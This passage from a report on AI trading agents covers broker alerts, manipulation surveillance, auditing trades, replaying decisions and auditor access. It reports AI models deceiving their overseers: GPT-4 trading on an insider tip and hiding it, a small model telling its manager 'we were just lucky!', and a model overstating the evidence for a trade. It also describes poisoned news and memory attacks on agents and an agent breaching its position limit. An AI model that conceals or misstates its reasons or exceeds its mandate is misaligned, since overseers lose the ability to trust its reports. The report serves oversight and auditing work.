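| No order above $5,000 | Never | $9,000 by day 60 |
| Halt for the day after a 2% loss | Never | $9,000 by day 60 |
| Alert when total losses reach 5% of the deposit | Day 17 | $2,500 |
| Alert when a month's estimated trading costs reach 1% of the deposit | Day 4 | $500 |
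| Alert when a day's purchases exceed the account's value | Day 1, at the 11th purchase | $50 |

The last rule is the most worth having. It measures turnover, which is how much the agent trades relative to the size of the account, and the broker can apply it using only its own records. This agent buys $150,000 of stock a day with $50,000, so counting sales, it trades six times the account's value every day. Finder puts total trading by Robinhood's agent customers at more than $1.6 billion, against roughly $250 million in their accounts. By that rough comparison, the average agent account took months to trade six times its value.

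Some customers want an agent that trades all day, so high turnover doesn't prove a fault. The broker should therefore ask the customer whether the trading is intended rather than block it. The alert should include the estimated cost, such as "Your agent's trading is costing you about $150 a day." A broker can estimate this by comparing each trade's price with the midpoint between the buying and selling quotes when the order arrived. The alert serves customers' interests more than those of brokers that earn money from each order, such as Robinhood.

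An agent that makes one bad purchase a week will never trigger a turnover rule, so the slower rule on total losses has to catch it. Ren and colleagues report that corrupted agent memory can also cause losses without triggering risk limits.

### Alerts and surveillance

Robinhood's existing alerts report each trade separately, after it happens. They suit a customer whose agent trades twice a week, since an unexpected purchase stands out. The owner of the agent in the example would get 60 notifications a day, each for a trade within the agent's limits, and would have to add up the costs herself.

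Surveillance means searching order records for suspicious patterns, usually signs of market manipulation. An agent can produce such patterns without anyone intending it. Robinhood's terms for its staff test listed several, including spoofing (placing orders with the intent to cancel them, to give a false impression of demand) and wash trading (trading with oneself to create fake activity). Robinhood held the tester responsible for such conduct whether or not they intended it.

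Nandi and colleagues saw an AI model do something close to wash trading by accident. They asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to act as a market maker, which means offering to buy and to sell the same stock at slightly different prices. With no controls, it placed an order that traded against one of its own in 10 of 30 sessions. A one-sentence reminder about conduct cut this to 2 of 30. A pre-trade check that rejected such orders necessarily cut it to zero.

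The agent still tried to trade with itself, so that zero does not measure its behavior. A broker that counts only surveillance alerts would conclude that the problem had gone away, so it should also count rejected orders. The full set of checks also reduced Sonnet's completed two-sided trading by about 15 percent. Of the 89 rejections, 63 came from a limit on how many price levels the agent could quote at once, and only 16 came from the check against trading with itself. Keeping the self-trading check and loosening the price-level limit would probably have prevented the same problem with a much smaller loss of trading. Few retail customers will ask an agent to make markets, but a platform can use the same method to measure which of its limits are blocking useful orders.

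In a test by Luo and colleagues, a standard statistical method detected manipulative orders better than the AI models a platform might use to monitor trading agents. The test used 900 marked orders from artificial trading records, half of them part of a manipulation pattern. Each monitor was scored by F1, which combines the share of its alerts that are right with the share of manipulative orders it finds. The statistical method, logistic regression, needs very little computing power and scored 89.2 percent after training on 900 labelled examples. The four language models scored between 60.6 and 70.9 percent, and a simple detector with fixed, hand-written thresholds scored 70.0 percent.

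The comparison favours the statistical method somewhat, because it was trained on records from the same generator as the test records, while the language models saw no examples. A broker with its own labelled cases could fairly use this advantage, though real manipulators won't follow the generator's templates. The language models also relied on clues that a real broker would lack. Their scores fell by 8 to 18 percentage points when the researchers replaced account names that hinted at a role with neutral ones.

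Even the trained detector, at 89.2 percent accuracy, would raise many false alarms in practice. Half of the test orders were manipulative, and it wrongly flagged roughly one in ten of the innocent ones. If only one order in a thousand were manipulative, about one alert in a hundred would be right. A broker that froze the customer's account at every alert would do so wrongly about 99 times in 100, so surveillance at this level of accuracy is better used to choose which accounts a person should review.

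Luo and colleagues also had models review orders with and without the trader's own explanation. Claude Fable wrongly approved 8 of 128 bad orders when given only the rules, the account and the order, and 19 when also given the explanation. An instruction to check the order explicitly reduced this to 2. The other three models showed no clear effect. A broker that uses a model to review orders can easily get this benefit by having it check the numbers before it reads any reasons, which are weak evidence.

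### Comparing accounts that use the same model

A platform with thousands of agent accounts can see patterns that no single customer could. One customer who complains that her agent bought 100 shares instead of $100 worth may have mistyped, but if forty customers of the same AI app report this in one day, the app or its model has probably changed. Similarly, if many unconnected accounts suddenly buy the same obscure stock, their agents may all have read the same false news story.

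Comparing agents on the same app also shows the broker what is normal. Thirty round trips a day stands out much more if the typical agent makes two a week. A broker could offer to tell each customer, free of charge, how her agent's turnover compares with that of the others. She would only have to let the broker include her data in the averages.

Grouping accounts by model is hard because a broker often can't tell which model an outside agent runs on. Robinhood knows which model each of its in-app agents uses, so it could study those first and then look for similar behaviour among outside agents.

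The larger worry is that many agents might buy or sell the same asset at once. 卜 suggests that agents could coordinate to do this, increasing volatility. Research on whether this happens is mixed. In Federal Reserve experiments that Ren and colleagues review, AI agents herded less than human subjects and relied mostly on their own information. But in TwinMarket, a simulated market with up to 1,000 AI investors, optimistic beliefs spread among agents and grew into self-fulfilling bubbles. In another simulation, agents with similar prompts behaved in correlated ways that could affect stability.

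These findings may conflict less than they seem to. In economics, herding usually means setting aside one's own information to follow other people. Agents that never observe each other can still all buy the same stock because they run on the same model, read the same news and have the same instructions. The Federal Reserve result is reassuring about imitation but is little evidence about this second kind of crowding. It is also consistent with another of the survey's findings, that models tend to copy an analyst's rating, even a fake one, when it appears in the text they are given. A thousand agents that read the same report could therefore make the same mistake independently.

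Crowding might start with prompts like Robinhood's sample instruction about little-known companies in the AI supply chain. Customers who copy it into the same few models may well end up with overlapping lists of small stocks, where even modest orders move the price. Because agent accounts hold so little money, this is a more realistic concern today than any effect on the whole market.

A broker could test for herding among agents with the Lakonishok–Shleifer–Vishny measure, which economists developed to study fund managers. Ren and colleagues mention the measure but found no study that applies it to live trading by agents. It is the gap between the share of traders in a stock who are buying and the share expected from buying across all stocks in that period, minus the gap that chance alone would produce. Suppose 200 agent accounts trade a stock in a day and 160 of them buy, while 55 percent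 of agents' trades across all stocks are purchases. The gap is 25 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a gap of about 3, so the measure is about 22 points.

Good news can make everyone buy, so a high number doesn't show that the model is responsible. The broker should calculate the same figure for customers who trade by hand and check whether the agents' trades are more one-sided. If they are, it can compare agents on the same app with agents on different apps to separate the effect of a shared model from the effect of automation.

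One broker's figures would still cover only its own customers, and the same model may be trading for people at many other firms. Ren and colleagues found no study that records coordination between agents across firms in a live market. If a broker found dangerous crowding, its options would also be crude. Pausing every account on one app, for example, would stop customers with good reasons to sell as well as those copying a bad idea.

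### Disconnection

The last control is to cut the agent off. This works against any kind of failure, even one nobody understands, provided somebody notices in time. The customer still has to deal with any open orders and positions herself.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes how an agent can make an unauthorised deal if it doesn't learn in time that its permission has been withdrawn. A broker can avoid this by having its own server refuse the agent's requests, which works whether or not the agent gets the message. Telling the agent in a chat to stop trading is a much weaker safeguard, particularly if a copy of it is running on a schedule somewhere else.

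Full disconnection can also be more than the customer needs. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes dividing an agent's permissions into four groups: looking up information, managing the portfolio, executing trades, and administrative actions such as changing the strategy or withdrawing cash. A platform could then narrow the agent's authority step by step. In the $50,000 example, the platform could respond to the turnover alert by suspending only new purchases. The agent could still sell holdings to protect the customer from a falling price, but it could not begin another round trip until she answered the alert.

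None of these measures can recover what the agent has already read about the customer's accounts. The agent's model provider may already have that information, and disconnecting the agent only prevents it from reading more.

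## Reconstructing a single trade after something goes wrong

Disconnecting an agent prevents further trades, but a customer who has lost money will want to know why. Someone has to reconstruct the decision behind the trade by establishing what the agent had read, what the customer had allowed and what the agent did. Ren and colleagues propose a simple test of whether a reviewer can work out how the agent reached one decision from the records alone, without relying on the agent's own explanation.

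The reviewer needs the time-stamped inputs the agent had when it decided, such as a price or a news story, and the explanation it wrote at the time. The reviewer also needs records that link the order to the plan or instruction behind it and to whatever authorised it, identify the model version, prompt and settings in use, and show who approved, changed or overrode the order. Together with the agent's stored memory and the broker's confirmation of the trade, these records form a decision record, the linked evidence for one order.

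Ren and colleagues found that no study in their November 2026 survey recorded more than three of these five elements. Alpha Arena, a 2025 contest in which AI models traded real money, kept the inputs, the reasoning and the links to orders. The system that Gong and colleagues designed to check an agent's proposals kept links to orders, human approvals and the version of the rules in force. A developer who combined these two designs would only have to add the version of the AI model, so the gap seems to come more from neglect than from technical difficulty.

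The finding is provisional because one person coded the studies, often from summaries, and most of the researchers wanted to measure an agent's performance rather than to prepare for a dispute. A commercial developer may keep better records than any of these researchers did.

### How far to trust each kind of record

Ren and colleagues rank evidence about an agent much as a financial auditor would. From weakest to strongest, their levels are:

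1. The agent's own account, meaning its stated reasons and confidence.
2. Internal records, such as logs of orders, tool calls and changes to memory.
3. Re-performance, which means running the agent again on the same inputs or on altered ones.
4. Model inspection, which means examining the model's internal workings.
5. External confirmation from an exchange, a broker or a public blockchain.

The ranking depends heavily on who could have altered the evidence. If the agent can rewrite its own log after a trade, the log counts as the agent's own report of what happened, no matter how detailed it is.

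Retail customers mostly can't use the fourth level, because inspection usually requires access to the model's files, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't release those of their leading models. A broker's statement belongs to the top level because it is external evidence about the agent, but if the customer's complaint is that the broker filled her order late, the broker is a party to the dispute and she needs the exchange's record. Either way, the statement proves how many shares she owns but doesn't show why the agent bought them.

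### The agent's stated reason

The best-known evidence that an agent may misstate its reasons comes from a 2023 experiment that is now mainly of historical interest. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4 play a trading agent under pressure and gave it an insider tip. According to Ren and colleagues, GPT-4 acted on the tip more often than not, then generally hid this from its manager. The firmest ban on illegal trading prevented nearly all such trades, but not every one.

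Researchers have since seen similar behavior in the same setting. *When Agents Collude* (2026) includes a transcript in which Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, trades on the tip and plans to report "a sudden market opportunity discovered through additional analysis". When its manager asks about the trade, it replies, "we were just lucky!" One transcript can't show how often this happens, and the model is much weaker than the ones customers now connect to their brokers.

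*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) reports guessing-game and stock-trading experiments on two families of open models and disputes what the 2023 result means. The 2023 experimenters gave GPT-4 its role and put it under pressure, so its behavior doesn't show that it formed a deceptive aim of its own. They also sampled its words with some randomness, so a false answer might have been one to which the model assigned a low probability. Shkolnikov found that a model can appear deceptive without any deceptive mechanism, but also found direct evidence that what the listener knows can affect a model's preference for a false answer.

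A reviewer doesn't have to settle that argument, because the stated reason is unreliable either way. The critique is more useful on explanations that a model gives later. Suppose someone asks several copies of a model to pick a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". With randomness turned off, all the copies are then in the same state. If they are next asked for their numbers with randomness turned on, they may give different answers, so they can't all be reporting a number picked earlier.

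When a customer asks her agent why it bought a stock last week, the model writes a new answer from the conversation so far, which now includes the purchase and perhaps the loss. A reason the agent logged before it placed the order is better evidence, but it is still only the agent's account. On financial classification tasks that Ren and colleagues review, models' explanations of which inputs mattered did not match the inputs that had driven their answers.

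Alpha Arena shows how much a reviewer can learn from a reason logged before the trade. In October 2025, the company Nof1 gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade crypto derivatives. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that four of the six lost money in just over two weeks, and that ChatGPT lost 63 percent. Much stronger models have replaced all six, but the contest's records are still unusually good because each order came with a short justification, a confidence score and an exit plan.

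Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* follows one trade from start to finish. On 19 October 2025, Claude bought 0.62 bitcoin with borrowed money, a position of about $67,000 in an account worth about $10,300. Claude justified the trade by citing two momentum indicators, at 62.5 and 116.5, and a price "well above" its recent average. Both indicator values match the prompt, but Claude overstated the price gap, which was only 0.2 percent.

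None of this shows that the indicators caused the purchase. Claude might have decided to buy for some other reason and then cited the numbers that supported the decision. Ren and colleagues note that in one Alpha Arena test, a model's visible reasoning differed from its internal reasoning, and that stated confidence did not track performance.

Alpha Arena was also an easy case because all of the market data was in the prompt and the exchange's public records let outsiders confirm the trades. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported in May that Nof1 was preparing a second season in which models could search the web. To check a model's reason for a trade in that season, a reviewer would also need a copy of each web page as it was when the model read it. Retail agents that read the news already create this problem, and a retail customer's stock orders don't appear on a public ledger.

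The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) recommends that each explanation of a trade cite the order's number and a hash of the market data, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor can then check, for example, whether the gap between buying and selling prices was as wide as the agent claimed. This check shows whether the stated reason was true, but it can't show whether that reason led the agent to trade. Often that is enough, because finding that an agent cited an event that never happened tells the reviewer where to investigate.

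### From the loss back to the headline

The fictional Nvidia trade from Ren and colleagues, described earlier, is an example. On Day 1, the agent reads the altered headline and stores a false belief based on it. It buys 2,000 shares on Day 3 and orders 1,000 more on Day 5, but only 800 of those fill. A loss on Day 9 prompts the review.

The survey sets the story at a trading firm, where the head of the desk approves the Day 5 order. In a retail version, a customer might use a developer's service that connects a hosted model to her broker. Say she has told the agent to buy Nvidia only on good news, to hold at most 3,000 shares, and to ask her before each order. (Few retail agent accounts could afford 3,000 shares, but the arithmetic is the same for three.)

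The customer should first preserve the records by disconnecting the agent, exporting her chat, downloading her account activity, and asking the developer, the model provider and the broker in writing to keep what they have. The request to the model provider is the most urgent because its logs may last only 30 days. She should also copy the agent's memory before asking it any questions, because an agent that can edit its own notes may change or delete the entry that explains the trade during the conversation.

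Next, the reviewer converts the timestamps in every log to one time zone to establish the order of events. The broker may record New York time, the developer's server may use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and the chat may show the customer's local time. An order at 10:10 in New York is at 14:10 or 15:10 UTC, depending on the season, so a one-hour mistake could make a headline appear to arrive after the trade it caused. The reviewer also matches each request in the developer's log with the same request in the broker's log. A request that appears only in the broker's log may mean that the developer's log is incomplete or that someone stole the agent's credentials.

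The reviewer then recovers the inputs, meaning all the text and data the model received for the Day 5 decision, including prices, account details, the customer's instructions and anything the software retrieved from memory. The headline arrived on Day 1 and may not be among them, so a reviewer who checked only the Day 5 inputs might see accurate prices and a genuine account balance and find nothing wrong.

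Identifying the model version and settings requires information from both the developer and the provider. The developer knows which model its software requested and what prompt it sent, while the provider knows which version answered. The version also matters because information from a model's training appears in no log. In one test that Ren and colleagues describe, the knowledge cutoffs of models from 2026 were three to six months earlier than their vendors stated.

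The stored beliefs connect Day 5 to Day 1. A good memory log would show the entry "NVDA outlook positive", when the agent wrote it, and which headline it came from. The reviewer can then check the news service's archive and find that it never published the headline. If the developer keeps only the memory's current contents, the reviewer will see the belief but not where it came from.

The order complied with the mandate. The agent held 2,000 shares and ordered 1,000 more, which would take it exactly to the limit of 3,000. It had what looked like good news, and the customer approved the order when asked. The fault lies in the information the agent received. If the request told the customer that an analyst had upgraded the stock, her approval means less than it seems to. The reviewer therefore needs the text she saw as well as the record of her approval.

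Comparing the agent's records with the broker's statement reveals a separate fault. The broker shows 2,000 + 800 = 2,800 shares, but the agent's memory shows 3,000 because the agent counted the whole Day 5 order as filled. The reviewer should check whether the order for the other 200 shares is still open, since it could fill later. If the price falls and the agent tries to sell 3,000 shares, a broker that bars customers from selling shares they don't own may reject the whole order, leaving the customer with all 2,800.

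The table below gives the decision record for the Day 5 order in this retail version.

| Field | In the example | Who would have to supply it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| News the agent read | "NVDA upgraded", Day 1 | Developer or model provider; the news service for its archive | Internal record, checked against an external one |
| Stored belief | "NVDA outlook positive", written Day 1 | Developer | Internal record |
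| Model version and settings | Model, prompt and settings in use on Day 5 | Developer and model provider | Internal record |
| Stated reason | "Upgrade signals upside", 90% confident | Developer, or the customer's chat | The agent's own account |
| Mandate | Good news only; at most 3,000 shares | Customer | Internal record |
| Approval | Customer agreed on Day 5 | Customer's chat, or the broker if she approved in its app | Internal record; external if the broker has it |
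| Order and fill | 1,000 ordered, 800 filled | Broker | External confirmation |
| Replay | Decision rerun with and without the belief | Developer, if the provider still offers the same model | Re-performance |

The 90 percent confidence is a claim to test, just like the reason given with it. In the survey's example, the agent's earlier calls at 90 percent confidence had been right only 60 percent of the time.

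### Replaying the decision

A replay runs the agent again on the same inputs to see whether it makes the same decision. The reviewer has to supply the saved prices and account data from Day 5, since live data would give the agent different inputs. She also has to disconnect the agent from the broker first, or it might buy another 1,000 shares during the test.

Even with identical inputs, the agent may make a different decision when run again. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, ran AI agents more than 4,700 times on 150 financial cases that involved judging suspicious transactions, approving proposed trades or fixing data errors. The frontier models in the test, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made the same decision on every run in 50 to 96 percent of cases, depending on the model and the task.

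Khatchadourian's summary describes small models as nearly perfectly repeatable but only 20 to 42 percent accurate. The detailed results support this mainly for one model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. A model with 20 billion parameters was repeatable in only 62 to 86 percent of cases. Qwen was consistent partly because it chose "modify" for 82 percent of the proposed trades, and it was right on 20 percent of them. A customer therefore can't infer from repeatability that an agent trades well.

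Newer models seem to repeat their decisions more often. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on 100 cases in July. On average, about 95 percent of the runs on a case gave the most common decision. This measure is more lenient than the earlier one, which would count roughly 83 to 93 percent of the cases as repeatable.

The steps behind those decisions varied much more. When the comparison included every tool the agent used, along with its requests and the results, agreement fell to between 45 and 52 percent. Some differences were trivial, such as the wording of a note, but others changed the evidence. In one case, Sonnet 5 searched a database of past problems in all three runs but used a different search term in one of them. That search found nothing, while the other two found an entry covering 50 earlier cases, yet Sonnet 5 made the same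 decision all three times.

Each of these cases had three possible decisions, and none involved trading. An agent looking for little-known companies in the AI supply chain can choose among thousands of stocks, so its choices will probably be harder to repeat. An agent that follows the rule "buy $100 when the price falls 2 percent" should be much easier to replay.

A replay may fail to reproduce an order because the model varies at random, the provider has updated it, or the log lacks an input. A failed replay therefore doesn't prove that someone falsified the log, that the agent broke its instructions or that the original trade was a mistake. If an agent makes a particular decision 90 percent of the time, about one replay in ten will fail even though nothing has changed. Three failures in a row would happen by chance only once in a thousand, so the reviewer should then look for a change in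 the model or a missing input. Repeated failure shows that the saved inputs and the current model don't reliably produce the order, so the reviewer can't use the replay to explain it.

A successful replay also doesn't prove that the agent acted correctly or that the record is complete. The agent may repeat its mistake, as Qwen did. Khatchadourian deleted tool requests from the logs of 48 runs, and the logs still agreed perfectly because they all had the same gap. Comparing them with a second record, made as each tool finished, revealed every deletion. Both records came from the same program, so a fault in it could have affected both. For a retail agent's requests to its broker, the broker's own log is a more independent second record because the developer can't edit it.

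The most informative replay deliberately changes one thing. If the agent orders Nvidia shares in 18 of 20 runs with the stored belief and in 3 of 20 without it, the belief almost certainly affected the decision, whatever reason the agent gave. To test the headline's effect, the reviewer has to remove both the headline and the belief stored in memory. Otherwise the agent will still read that Nvidia's outlook is positive, and the headline will wrongly appear to have had no effect.

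A customer who used ChatGPT or Claude directly can only approximate this test. She can paste the same text into a new conversation, but she can't see all of the app's instructions to the model and may no longer be able to choose the same model. A newer model may also have learned in training what Nvidia's stock did next, so its decision is a poor guide to what the original model would have done.

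### Finding the other trades

Once the reviewer has found the false belief, she works forward from Day 1 to find every decision it affected. In the survey's example, both Nvidia purchases relied on it, but a bond trade on Day 4 did not, so she leaves that trade alone. Tracing these decisions is easy only if the log shows which stored notes the agent used for each order. Otherwise, she has to replay every later trade with and without the belief, or treat them all as suspect.

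A reviewer should also check trades that broke even or made a profit, because checking only the losses would miss some of the affected trades. Ren and colleagues describe a study of attacks on teams of trading agents in which the median loss from a successful attack was zero. In another experiment, tampering with an agent's stored state led to a 61 percent loss. Corrupted information can thus have no visible effect for a while and then cause great damage.

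Other customers may be affected too, since the developer's service may have sent the same headline to all its users' agents. Only the developer can search those agents' memories for the belief, but the broker can list other agent accounts that bought Nvidia on the same days, which would at least show whom to ask.

The search is harder when several AI agents divide the work, such as when one reads the news and another places orders. On a 2025 benchmark of failures by teams of agents, the best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the decisive step in 14.2 percent. Newer models may do better, but none of the trading studies in the survey tested whether a reviewer could start from a known loss and find both the fault and every decision it affected.

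### Using one AI model to audit another

Few customers would go through all of this for a $100 purchase, and human reviewers can't read every decision by agents that trade around the clock. Ren and colleagues therefore propose an "audit sub-agent", an AI model that helps review another agent's trades after the fact.

In this design, ordinary software handles the tasks that have definite answers, such as storing the decision records, running the replays and comparing the agent's record of its holdings with the broker's. The sub-agent reads the results, puts events in order, picks out the cases that need attention and drafts findings. A human auditor or a regulator then decides whether to accept the findings. The sub-agent can't change the records or the trading agent, and it must cite the records behind each finding and state how strong they are. The sub-agent should also run on a model from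 a different family than the trading agent's, since two copies of the same model may have the same blind spots.

The citation rule lets a human check each audit finding against the records without having to trust the model that wrote it. Ren and colleagues use the rule to answer an objection they raise themselves, that having one model audit another only adds a second unverified account. For example, if the trading agent's stated reason for buying Nvidia is an upgrade, and the auditing model's report rates that reason as reasonable, the customer still has no more evidence that the explanation is true.

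That answer works better for false findings than for missing ones. If the sub-agent wrongly reports that the news service published the upgrade, a human who opens the cited archive will see the error. If the sub-agent never looks at the Day 1 headline, its report will have no citation for the human to check. People also tend to defer to automated results, so a reviewer with fifty reports to sign may not open the records.

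Tests of AI judges in banking support the objection. Khatchadourian had two AI systems decide whether to allow actions in 108 invented situations with known correct answers. One system almost always gave the same verdict when asked again but was right only 54.5 percent of the time. The other was slightly less consistent but was right 82.6 percent of the time. An auditing model that gives the same answer every time may therefore be consistently wrong.

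The explanation given by the agent under review also influenced the first system's decisions. In a case about an expired referral offer, the system wrongly allowed the action in 18 of 20 trials when it could read the agent's reasoning, and in 1 of 20 when it could not. Removing the reasoning also shortened the text, which may explain part of the difference. The other system blocked the action every time. Still, Luo and colleagues saw the same effect in one model that reviewed orders, so an audit sub-agent should also read the trading agent's reasons last.

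Ren and colleagues suggest testing the design by planting known faults in an agent's records and comparing the sub-agent's findings with those of the ordinary software alone. In the Nvidia example, the software could already detect the 200-share gap and the headline missing from the archive. The sub-agent would be worth having if it also found something less mechanical, such as a purchase of another chip company's stock that the agent based on Nvidia's apparent success.

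## What access an outside auditor needs

The access an outside auditor needs depends on the question they have to answer. Unlike a customer reviewing her own agent, who already has her chats and account statements, the auditor starts with no records.

Most customers will want to know whether the agent stayed within its mandate. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) extends this question to every economically important step in a chain that can include other companies' services. If the mandate was "no more than $500 in one stock", the auditor can check compliance from the broker's records alone. If it was "buy only on good news", the auditor also needs the news the agent read.

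A customer choosing between agents may want to know whether the advertised returns are real. To check them, an auditor needs statements that show deposits, withdrawals and fees, because a $1,000 deposit can otherwise look like a $1,000 profit. The auditor also needs a list of every agent the developer has run. If a developer starts 64 agents with no skill, each with an even chance of making money in any month, on average one will make money six months in a row, and the developer can advertise only that one.

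Some advertised returns come from backtests, which simulate trading on past prices. An agent's model may have learned in training what those prices did next. Ren and colleagues report that the return of one trading agent, FinMem, fell by about 72 percent when researchers reran it on a period after its model's training data ended. An auditor should therefore give little weight to results from before the end of a model's training data.

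Whether a service treats its customers fairly is harder to check, because the auditor has to compare many accounts. Suppose a developer's agent buys the same small stock for 1,000 customers, and the buying pushes the price from $10.00 to $10.20. Someone has to buy last and pay more, but it would be unfair if the developer's own staff always bought first. Checking each agent separately can miss this kind of problem. In credit simulations that Ren and colleagues review, every agent passed its own fairness check, but the agents together disadvantaged one group.

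Before allowing an agent, a platform needs to know whether it is safe to offer. Good past behavior isn't enough to show this. In PortBench, a test that Ren and colleagues also review, models that followed every rule still suffered large losses under stress. The auditor therefore has to run the agent in situations it hasn't yet encountered, such as a market crash or a fake news story.

### Four levels of access

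AI audit researchers usually classify access by how much of the model the auditor can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes black-box access, where the auditor can only send queries and read the outputs, from white-box access to the model's inner workings. It adds "outside-the-box" access to material such as code, documentation and internal test results. The auditor of a trading agent also needs to know what happened in the account, so it helps to treat account records, the agent's logs and prompts, its exact configuration, and the model's internals as separate kinds of access.

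Account records cover orders, fills, positions, fees and transfers. An auditor can use them to check what the account actually earned and whether the agent kept to limits on money, products and order size. The customer can share her own records by downloading her statements. A regulator can compel a broker to hand over other customers' records, but a private auditor needs the broker's agreement. The broker could protect those customers' privacy by replacing names with codes, though it would still have to mark the accounts that belong to the developer's staff.

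An auditor can use logs and prompts to see what the agent read, what the customer asked for, which orders the software held back and when a person stepped in. The customer can share her own chats, but the developer and the model provider each control their own logs and may have deleted them. The developer may also refuse to share its prompt because that is the main thing a competitor could copy. Privacy is a problem too, because an agent connected to Robinhood can read all of a customer's accounts, so its logs may contain holdings unrelated to the audit.

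A developer can publish a hash of each day's log when the day ends. Months later, it can show the auditor only the logs for the sampled days, and the auditor can compare them with the hashes to see whether anyone has changed them since. This check won't detect events that the software never logged.

The exact configuration means the model version, prompts, settings, tools and stored memory, set up so that the auditor can run the agent without touching a real account. The auditor can then measure how often the agent repeats a decision and test it in new situations. In one study that Ren and colleagues review, attackers tricked the AI risk manager in a team of trading agents and flipped its decision on at least 95 percent of the days when an attack was possible. An auditor could not responsibly test such an attack with a customer's money. The developer has to consent to these tests, and the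 provider has to keep offering the same version of the model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access, which lets the auditor query the actual system and see how it would behave. An auditor needs at least that much access to assess an agent's safety, but needs only the account records to check whether the agent exceeded a $500 limit last month.

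Casper and colleagues explain that access to a model's internals lets an auditor mount stronger attacks on the model, interpret it more thoroughly and train it further. Ren and colleagues describe one study that linked a model's internal activity to concepts such as risk aversion. In another, researchers could tell from internal activity that a rival had manipulated how market data was presented, but this alone did not identify the harmful prices that resulted. Unless the model is open-weight, the provider must consent to this access, and it will worry about leaks of its most valuable secret. A customer rarely needs such access. For example, if her agent bought $600 of a stock despite a $500 limit, it broke the limit regardless of what happened inside the model.

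The table below shows what each level of access adds.

| Access | Stayed within the mandate? | Returns real? | Customers treated fairly? | Safe to offer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account records | Limits on money, products and size | The account's actual return | Differences in price and timing, if the auditor has all accounts | Past losses only |
| Logs and prompts | Rules about reasons, such as "only on good news" | Outages and trades made by hand | Whether customers' agents had different instructions | Near-misses, such as rejected orders |
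| Exact configuration and replay | How often the agent would repeat a breach | Whether a backtest holds up on newer data | Whether changing only the customer's details changes the trade | Behavior in the situations tested |
| Model internals | Very little | Very little | Possible hidden biases | Possible hidden weaknesses |

Outside auditors rarely get to choose their level of access. *Access Denied* (2025), a paper on data access for algorithm audits, cites earlier work that identified insufficient access as the main weakness of such audits. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that AI companies are becoming more secretive as competition grows, and that this makes auditing methods that only query the system more attractive. Two 2026 studies show how much can be learned about trading agents from limited records.

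### Judging crypto agents from daily balances

Some crypto agents are unusually easy to study because they trade from public blockchain addresses. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) began with more than 1,900 crypto projects labeled as AI and examined ten investment agents more closely. Only three of the ten actively traded pooled money. Four of the ten had public addresses, but even for those, Yu and colleagues could not tell whether software or a person had started each trade. They learned more by asking the team behind Virtuals Protocol, a platform where developers had launched over 17,000 agents. The team said that few of these agents had advanced trading abilities.

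To measure returns, Yu and colleagues chose 11 projects on the Solana blockchain. Each project invested a pool of crypto, called its treasury, and had its own token that the public could buy. They inferred trades from daily balances. If a wallet held 100 more tokens than the day before, they counted this as a purchase of 100 tokens at that day's median price.

By the end of February 2026, the treasuries were ahead by $34.3 million, while the 925,323 wallets that had held the tokens were behind by $191.7 million. Anyone who looked only at the treasuries would have missed the token holders' losses. The treasuries' profit is uncertain because it includes unsold tokens at their market price. Many were small tokens whose price would probably fall if a treasury tried to sell.

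The figure for the holders' loss is uncertain because daily balances don't show whether tokens were bought or received as a gift. If a project gives someone 1,000 tokens when the price is $5 and the price then falls to $1, this method records a $4,000 loss even though that person paid nothing.

One project, Aiccelerate DAO, had about 1 percent of the wallets, but their average loss of $16,614 adds up to about $166 million, or 87 percent of the total net loss. A single wallet accounts for $56.7 million of that, about a fifth of the token's value at its peak, and could well belong to the project or an exchange rather than an investor. The finding that 62 percent of wallets lost money is more reliable, because no single wallet can change it much. Yu and colleagues give two figures for the holders' combined gains at the peak, $2.4 billion and $3.85 billion, without explaining the difference.

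Yu and Sui work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, and Zhao works at Ava Labs, which develops a competitor to Solana. The paper lists none of them as working for the projects they studied, but it contains no statement about whether they or their employers own the tokens, which readers of an audit would expect to know.

### Testing four agents against their own rules

Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) had much better records for *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, because they studied agents run by their own company, Hygentra. From February to August 2026, Hygentra ran four crypto agents, which together closed 2,627 positions. Of these, 2,144 were simulated at live prices and 483 used real orders on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange. Each agent set a stop for every position, the loss at which the software should close it, and could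 have at most five positions open at once.

Five tests of the agents' conduct checked whether losses stayed within the stops, whether stops changed in volatile markets, whether agents set wider stops after losing, whether they traded more often after losing, and whether they kept to five positions. Four other tests checked whether a few lucky assets explained the results.

The agents passed three of the conduct tests and partly passed the other two. By value, 97.5 percent of losses fell within the stops. In the clearest failure, one agent reached seven open positions and stayed above its limit for 28 days. That agent was the most profitable of the four, so a customer who looked only at returns would have had no reason to suspect it. In the asset tests, one agent's small overall gain became a loss without its trades in either Dogecoin or Solana.

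Some of the tests are weaker than they sound. About 89 percent of the records lack the position size, so an agent could have doubled its bet after every loss and still passed the test for wider stops. Naja and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the agents did not bet more to win back losses.

The test for more frequent trading doesn't work if an agent holds one position at a time. Every trade after the first then follows exactly one other trade, so the share of trades that follow a loss will match the agent's loss rate, however quickly it trades after losing. The test has some power when positions overlap, but an auditor would do better to measure the time between each loss and the next trade.

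No test covered the most obvious question about the mandate, which is whether the agents traded only the assets they were allowed to. Hygentra declared 12 permitted assets, but 165 positions, about 6 percent, were in two others, XRP and Litecoin. Naja and colleagues disclose this and show that removing those positions doesn't change their main results. That check concerns profits, but a customer who had limited her agent to the 12 assets would regard all 165 positions as breaches.

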